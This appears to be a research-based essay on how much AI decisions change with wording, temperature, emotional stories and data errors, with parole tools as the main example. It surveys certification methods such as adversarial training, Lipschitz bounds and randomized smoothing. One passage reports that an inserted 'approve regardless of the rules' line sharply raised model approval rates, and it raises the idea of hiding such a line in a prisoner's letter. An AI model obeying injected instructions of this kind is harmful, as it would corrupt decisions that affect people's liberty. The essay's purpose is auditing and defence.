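At temperature T = 1, the model answers "release" 62 percent of the time under the first wording and 38 percent under the second. At T = 0.2, the figures are 92 and 8 percent. At T = 0, the first wording always produces "release" and the second always produces "deny". Lowering the temperature makes each answer more repeatable without changing the underlying scores.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, tested Qwen3.6-27B by having it choose the better of two answers under 48 different wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35 percent to less than 1 percent, but disagreement caused by the wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Overall agreement between calls with different wordings still improved, from 57 to 71 percent. Someone who only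 repeated the same request at temperature 0 would have seen near-perfect stability and missed the effect of the wording.

### Rewording the case

The most direct evidence about official decisions comes from consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that imitated writers of different ages, places, education and social class. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

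GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3 percent of the time. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the rate was 2.6 to 3.3 percent. These rates look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-5-mini awarded it in 11.4 percent of decisions, and making the same number of awards at random would have produced disagreement 20 percent of the time, more than three times its actual rate.

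Some of the disagreement had causes other than wording. When GPT-4o-mini processed identical texts again on a later day, 2.8 percent of its decisions changed, counting all three remedies. Some rewrites also changed a fact. Two other models checked the rewrites of 40 complaints. One flagged a change that could matter in 3.3 percent of the rewrites, and the other in 11.7 percent. Leaving out the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement on those complaints only from 5.0 to 4.7 percent.

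The largest average difference between groups was only 0.47 percentage points, in favor of the college-educated style. Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's gaps in remedies by education and class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps. It also did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more stable. Decisions can also depend on the wording of the standardized version.

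Spelling mistakes affect recent models less than older ones. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four models judge whether a passage supported a stereotype about one of two people or neither, then added typing errors to about a quarter of the words. GPT-5.4 changed 1.7 percent of its judgements, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed 10.7 percent. The older model's changes were overwhelmingly from "neither" to a finding of bias. If a parole model behaved the same way, typing errors by prison staff would count against prisoners as a group instead of adding random error.

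Law exams show a similar weakness, though only in small or older models. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, gave three OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers misspelled every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Few prison files are misspelled that badly, but many contain pages irrelevant to the decision.

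Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four models as graders and found that extra spaces and blank lines often disrupted them more than a paraphrase did. The models were less reliable at marking school essays from 1 to 6 than at giving yes-or-no verdicts on safety. The essay test used only ten samples for each kind of change, so its exact percentages mean little.

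Answers were least stable on questions about what legal terms cover. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), 15 models judged 138 scenarios, with each question phrased nine ways. Both answers appeared in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. However, a combination counted as stable only if all nine answers matched, and some phrasings added a negation or had the model say whether it disagreed with a statement. Four of the nine phrasings produced 67 percent of the minority answers, so much of the inconsistency may come from awkward questions rather than uncertainty about the law. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer model families, including GPT-5.5, kept the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate could be about 20 points lower.

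### Hardship stories and explicit rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, got a much more reassuring result. They wrote nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals, each with explicit rules and one correct decision. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. One version adds a vivid story about losing a home, and another adds a passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Neither changes the credit score, so the answer should still be "deny". A third version raises the score to 700, so the answer should change.

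Eight models decided each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The emotional stories changed the rate of favorable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4. More intense stories did not have a larger effect. Earlier research on people, including jurors told to disregard evidence, typically finds effects equivalent to moving a 50 percent rate by about 15 to 36 percentage points. Chun and Elkins did not test people on their own cases, so the comparison is indirect, but that would not easily explain such a large gap.

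The instructions told the models to ignore the stories, which might explain the main result. When Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the shift was 1.0 point. When they also deleted the rules that excluded personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8, so a modest effect is possible under those conditions. Reasoning models and a temperature of 0 gave results similar to the main test.

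In the financial and medical cases, the models changed their decisions 97 to 100 percent of the time when a decisive fact changed. A one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules also raised the approval rate from 33.8 to 84.8 percent, although Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly responded to it. The researchers placed this line before the model's own instructions, so the test doesn't show whether a prisoner could get the same effect by hiding it in a letter.

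Few individual decisions changed either, with only 2.9 percent of matched pairs differing. Chun and Elkins also report a smaller test with stronger stories, in which 43 percent of pairs differed while the average moved by only 0.6 points. The 43 percent figure is probably the result of a matching error. A third of the nine cases called for the favorable decision, so about 44 percent of pairs would differ if answers from unrelated cases were paired at random.

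### Whether clear rules explain the difference

On these figures, the reassuring study and the complaints study are more similar than they seem. Both found average shifts near zero, with a few percent of individual decisions changing. The appeals cases differ from both, because GPT-4o and Gemini gave conflicting answers on nearly half the questions.

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a minimum credit score of 680, from standards, such as whether someone acted reasonably. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) treats judgements of reasonableness as a useful test of AI for this reason. Under a rule, one answer should score far above the other, so rounding errors and stray sentences rarely matter. Under a standard on which good judges disagree, the two answers may score almost the same, so these small differences can decide the case. The 500 appeals all came from split panels, so many were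 probably near-ties.

The results within Chun and Elkins's study fit this explanation. In two of the academic cases, which required a judgement about documents, the models responded correctly to a changed fact only 44 and 55 percent of the time. In three other cases with no clear answer, stories moved decisions by 2.3 points on average. In one of these three, the question was whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the shift was 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9. These results are suggestive but could be due to chance.

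Clear rules did not completely remove the effect. In five immigration cases, which the researchers chose for their definite criteria, stories raised favorable decisions by 0.8 points, and the interval excluded zero. Most models barely changed, but Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points. The most emotional case, an asylum case with accounts of torture, showed no shift.

An open question can also get a stable answer if the documents strongly favor one. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a clause in real contracts and asked what it had contained. Language models recovered it 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for experienced lawyers, and different models and prompts consistently produced the same answer. When the parties had chosen unusual terms, the models' accuracy fell to around 60 percent. Stability seems to depend on how strongly the material favors one answer,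 and an explicit rule is one way to strengthen that support.

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the rule. The appeals experiment gave older models the same text repeatedly, while Chun and Elkins added stories and used newer models. A proper test would give one model the same facts and the same changes, and vary only whether the instructions contained a rule or a standard.

### Reading a parole file

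No published study appears to have tested a language model on parole files. Rosen and Culotta's court model predicts the next event in a criminal case, which is a different task. The closest study may be *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), which concerns disability benefits. Changing the photograph or the order of the information had no significant effect on the models or on human experts, yet both made inconsistent decisions. A parole model could therefore pass a test for one kind of irrelevant influence and still be unreliable.

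Some conditions for parole are close to the rules Chun and Elkins used. Louisiana, for example, requires three years without a major disciplinary offense. A language model should apply that condition consistently once it has the right date, but ordinary software could do the same with no randomness. Boards would want a language model to read prose such as officers' reports, letters from relatives, and plans for life after release. Someone has to decide whether a scuffle in the canteen was a major offense or whether a plan is realistic, and for those judgments the evidence from appeals cases is more relevant than the evidence from credit scores.

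Ignoring emotional material may also be a mistake in parole decisions. The story about losing a home had no bearing on the applicant's credit score, but a prisoner's account of remorse or recovery from addiction may be evidence of lower risk. Chun and Elkins warn that resistance to emotional content may be undesirable where compassion is appropriate. A parole board would need to know whether the model responded to the facts in a letter or to how well the prisoner wrote.

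A parole board could test a model's stability by submitting the same file repeatedly and then submitting versions with the same facts in different words. Without the repeats, the board would blame the wording for changes that would have happened anyway. Taking a majority vote over many runs makes the result more repeatable but hides how often the runs disagree. If a model recommends denial in 70 percent of runs, a majority of 11 runs will recommend it 92 percent of the time. A board member who saw that 14 of 20 runs favored denial would have more reason to reread the file than one who saw only the majority result.

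The board would also have to set the number of runs and the wording of the question in advance. Otherwise, an official who wanted a particular recommendation could keep rerunning a close case until the model gave it. If the model recommended release in one run out of 20 on average, an official who ran it 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of seeing release recommended at least once.

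## Networks built to be stable, and what that costs

Submitting a file twice or rewording it can reveal that a model is unstable, but doesn't make it stable. Researchers have developed several ways to build networks that react less to small changes, and some of these methods also provide certificates that an answer is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats stability and proof as separate goals, since a network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. The linear parole score gives everyone an exact certificate, but Prisoner A's is only 0.0071, less than one rating point.

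### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on past cases. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the most damaging altered version of each case. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, write the quantity to minimize as

average of [ loss(f(x), y) + λ × max loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the true outcome of case x, the maximum covers every permitted perturbation δ, and λ sets how much the altered cases count. At each step, an attack searches for the worst δ for a case, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce both losses.

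Suppose Prisoner A did not reoffend, and δ may change each rating by one point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. On A's real file, the loss is 0.37 for the toy network and 0.65 for the linear model, so the network does better under ordinary training. Raising both ratings by a point increases the network's loss to 1.17 and the linear model's to only 0.73. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.54 and 1.39, so the linear model does better under adversarial training in this case.

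The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the method cannot certify that a network is stable. For images, it also requires a lot of data and computation. Brau and colleagues report that one leading CIFAR-10 network learned from 300 million generated images and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach 74 percent accuracy under attack. Its developers estimated that reaching the likely ceiling of about 90 percent would take around 10^30 operations.

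### Limiting the slope of every layer

A second approach keeps the Lipschitz constant L small and known. If no layer can stretch a distance, neither can the whole network, so L is at most 1. For Euclidean distances, the certificate is then

certified distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

where L limits the change in all the scores taken together.

Rescaling a finished network does not increase its certified distance. The toy network's two layers can stretch distances by factors of 20 and 8√2. Dividing out those factors makes L at most 1 but shrinks A's score from −0.8 to −0.0035. The certified distance is then 0.0035, half the true margin and the same as the original bound of 226 gave. Developers have to apply the limit during training and train the network to leave wide gaps between scores.

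Many recent designs use orthogonal weights, which rotate or reflect a layer's inputs without changing the distances between them. Multiplying the layers' limits then overestimates the slope much less. In the two-rating example, the ideal score would be (x1 + x2 − 0.95)/√2. This score equals the distance to the boundary, so it certifies every prisoner's full margin.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. The table shows the share of test images that their networks labeled correctly, and the share they both labeled correctly and certified at a given distance. The CIFAR networks also trained on generated images.

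| Images | Certified distance | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These certified distances are small. In a picture with 150,528 pixel values, a distance of 0.14 allows every value to change by about a tenth of a brightness step. The ImageNet attacks in Bunzel's comparison could change every value by 4 steps, a distance of up to 6.1. The certified networks are also much less accurate than the best ordinary ImageNet model in that comparison, which labeled 91.0 percent of images correctly.

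The method does not yet suit language models. Their attention layers, which relate each word to the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no one who has certified a network with such layers at comparable distances.

A certificate also depends on the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the published code for one slope-limited method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of handwritten test digits at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded. A common shortcut for measuring a layer's stretch can also underestimate it, making the certified distance too large.

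### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however steep. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy and return the most common answer. The noise in each field follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no perturbation shorter than

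R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With two answers, the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

The proof considers every classifier that gives the winning answer to a share pA of the noisy copies. Of these, the classifier that loses its majority fastest as the input moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even that classifier keeps its majority until the input has moved a distance R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a longer distance from the two probabilities alone.

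Suppose the noise added to Prisoner A's inputs has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, or five rating points. A is 0.0071 from the boundary, which is 0.141 standard deviations, so 55.6 percent of noisy copies get "release". The formula gives R = 0.05 × 0.141 = 0.0071, which is exactly A's distance from the boundary. The toy network and the linear score give the same result because they share a flat boundary.

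In practice, the authority has to estimate the 55.6 percent from a sample. If 556 of 1,000 copies got "release", it could be 99.9 percent confident only that the true share was above about 50.7 percent, which certifies a distance of 0.0009. With 100,000 copies, the certified distance would be about 0.006. With only 100 copies, the decision could also change from run to run, with a majority favoring denying A about 11 percent of the time, unless the authority fixed the random numbers in advance.

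On ImageNet, smoothing did better in 2019 than slope limits do now. Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37 percent of images at a distance of 1, compared with 22.4 percent for Hu and colleagues, who used slope limits. However, the guarantee from smoothing holds only with high probability. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further improvements from removing the noise before classifying each copy. The certified distances are much smaller when every input may change at once, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes to theoretical limits.

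### Checking a small network exactly

An exact verifier either proves that no input within a given distance gets a different answer or finds one that does. Each unit in a ReLU network is either off or on, and while the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The toy network has only three patterns (both units off, one on, or both on), so a solver can check each one. With 50 units there could be up to 2^50 patterns, about a quadrillion. Solvers can rule out many of them in groups, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

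*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) used a solver to check whether changing only a person's ethnicity could ever change a prediction by small networks (up to 50 units) trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data. The solver found such cases within 26 seconds, even among predictions made with 99 percent confidence. At 99.9 percent, it proved that none existed, but this took 171 minutes. Outcomes in this data are hard to predict, so few people should get predictions that confident, and the proof probably protects hardly anyone. When only gender changed, the solver found cases where the prediction changed at every confidence level.

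*FairQuant* (2024) certified much larger networks by a different method. It calculates the range of scores that a block of possible files could receive, and splits the block in two if the range is too wide to settle the answer. The researchers used COMPAS data to train seven networks, each with six inputs and between 24 and 10,000 units. Switching race between white and non-white provably left the prediction unchanged for 97.3 to 98.2 percent of possible inputs, and provably changed it for the rest. The method took less than two minutes per network.

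Those percentages give every possible input equal weight, so the share of real people affected could be higher or lower. They are also all multiples of 1/625 (for the smallest network, 17 of 625 combinations failed), so the other five inputs seem to have only 625 possible combinations. A computer could simply have tried them all.

A certificate could also have helped someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who could not learn how one wrong answer affected his secret COMPAS score. He would still have needed someone to correct the answer. *FairProof* (2024) describes a system in which a company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, a kind of sealed copy. The company then gives each person a certificate and a proof that it used those weights, without revealing them.

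### Scores that a better record cannot raise

A score is monotone in a field if raising that field never lowers the score. A parole authority would want a risk score to be monotone in convictions and never to rise when someone completes more programs. A network does not guarantee either property. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) reports that, on the Broward County data, two misdemeanor charges were scored as higher risk than two felony charges.

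*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) combines monotonicity with a slope limit. Developers first build a network g whose score changes by at most λ for each unit of any input. They then add λ times each input that should only raise the risk:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs)

If λ is 8, g can fall by at most 8 for each unit increase in a chosen input, but the added term rises by 8, so the total never falls and can rise by at most 16. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses a different method and reports higher accuracy than earlier monotone models on several datasets, including COMPAS.

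A monotone model can still be unstable. The toy network is, even though it is monotone in both ratings. PATTERN's points never fall as criminal history points rise, but they jump by 8 when criminal history points go from three to four. Monotonicity does make a score easier to check, however. If a prisoner stays at low risk when every plausible error that would raise his score is introduced at once, he also stays at low risk under any smaller combination of those errors.

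Suppose the 28-year-old from the PATTERN example had two criminal history points instead, and staff could make three errors in scoring him: adding a history point, counting his incident report twice and leaving out his work program. With all three errors, his totals would be 36 and 19, still low risk on both scales. This one calculation covers all eight combinations of errors.

### Wrong answers on a form

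Certified distances suit fields that can change by small amounts. When yes-or-no answers are coded as 1 or 0, a wrong answer changes the input by a distance of 1, so a certificate for any smaller distance does not cover it. A certificate for a distance of 1 would, but if ages are also scaled to run from 0 to 1, it would cover replacing the youngest prisoner's age with the oldest's, and a useful model should often change its decision in that case. Smoothing has a related problem, because the noise it adds turns yes-or-no answers into values such as 0.3, which never occur in real files.

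For a short questionnaire, the authority can instead try every plausible correction. If up to three of 137 yes-or-no answers are wrong, there are only 428,673 possible corrections. If none of them reverses the decision, the authority has proved that the decision is stable to those changes. This works for a network, a forest of decision trees or a secret formula, because the authority only needs to query the model.

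In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) developed a version for forms with too many possible changes to list. The tester first states which fields can change, in which direction, and which must change together. For example, if prior arrests fall to zero, prior felonies must too. A program then draws random files that obey these rules and submits them to the model. Responsiveness is the probability that an allowed change leads to a chosen answer.

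Suppose a tester wants evidence that fewer than 1 percent of allowed changes would reverse a denial. If the true figure were 1 percent, the chance that none of 299 random changes would reverse it is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. So if none of the 299 does, the test supports the claim at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But if only one change in 1,000 reversed the decision, 299 tries would miss it 74 percent of the time, and that change might be the clerk's actual mistake. A full search is safer when one is possible.

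### Too much stability

A model that ignores a real change is also wrong. Cheon and colleagues tested this with Justice Department records on 29,400 defendants from New York State. They trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model to predict rearrest within three years. They then tested changes to each person's record, allowing prior arrests to fall as low as zero and program participation to rise, while keeping age and other personal facts fixed. For many people predicted to be rearrested, almost none of these changes altered the prediction.

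Cheon and colleagues put the share at 17.3 percent of those predicted to reoffend. But the 5,084 people they count are 17.3 percent of all 29,400 defendants, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. Age at release and a record of drug abuse accounted for much of the problem. They also cite a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission that predicted every male defendant under 21 would reoffend, whatever his criminal history, which outside audits had not caught.

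The test shows that neither a clean record nor more programs would have helped. Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing in Louisiana, was told much the same about his TIGER score. The test does not show that these predictions were inaccurate, because nobody can erase past arrests and young people do reoffend more. But if rehabilitation lowers risk, a model like this will keep overestimating the risk of people who have changed.

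Ross and colleagues reversed adversarial training to address this. They replaced the maximum in the formula with a minimum and the true outcome with the favorable one, so that training rewards a model if some permitted change would turn a refusal into an approval. On COMPAS data, the share of refused people who had such a change rose from 58 to 100 percent, while accuracy fell from 66.7 to 56.5 percent. The precision and recall they report imply that the model gave favorable predictions to about 98 percent of all people, up from about 72 percent. Nearly everyone could therefore get an approval, mainly because the model refused almost no one.

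Developers cannot make a model respond to a real change in the input but ignore an error that produces the same input. If a file lists no completed program, the model gives the same output whether the prisoner never took one or a clerk forgot to record it, so someone has to check the record.

### People at the cut-off

No training method can give everyone a wide margin. Raising one rating by one point at a time turns Prisoner C's file into Prisoner D's in 80 steps. Any rule that releases C and denies D must reverse its decision in at least one of those steps, so some files must be one point away from the opposite decision.

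A parole authority can at least report how small a change would have reversed a decision, though this doesn't alter the decision itself. With a notice such as "Denied, but one fewer incident report would have meant release", a prisoner knows which entry to check, and a board member knows not to read too much into the result.

The classifier can also abstain. Brau and colleagues describe one method that adds an "abstain" class, which the classifier chooses whenever the certified distance is too short. If the toy authority used the ideal score and required a distance of 0.01, it would abstain for A and B and for about 2.7 percent of the square of possible prisoners. No change shorter than 0.02 could then turn a release into a denial. But there would be new boundaries between deciding and abstaining, and these would matter most if people stayed in prison whenever the model abstained.

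Sending these cases to a parole board lets the prisoner dispute an entry, but the board's own decisions are inconsistent. The three options work best together. The model could abstain near the cut-off, and the board could receive the margin and a list of the entries that would reverse the result, so it would know what to verify first. This would add few hearings in the toy example, but a real authority would first have to count how many of its prisoners are that close to the cut-off.

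### Robustness as a legal duty

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorized outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Bastounis and colleagues describe "high-risk" as a broad category that includes law enforcement, so it could well cover a parole tool such as Catalonia's RisCanvi. They argue that such general duties, which set no numerical limits, must take account of the theorems showing that some instability is inevitable.

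The objection is strongest for image classifiers, because many of those theorems depend on very large numbers of inputs. With a short parole form, developers can do much more. But if a law required that no small change ever reverse a decision, the argument about C and D would still apply, and only a rule that gave everyone the same decision could comply. A certificate also would not settle whether a tool was good enough, because an answer can be proved stable and still be wrong.

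Regulators could instead set a duty that an authority can measure. They could require the authority to list the plausible errors in each field and publish the share of prisoners whose decision a single such error would reverse, alongside the tool's accuracy.
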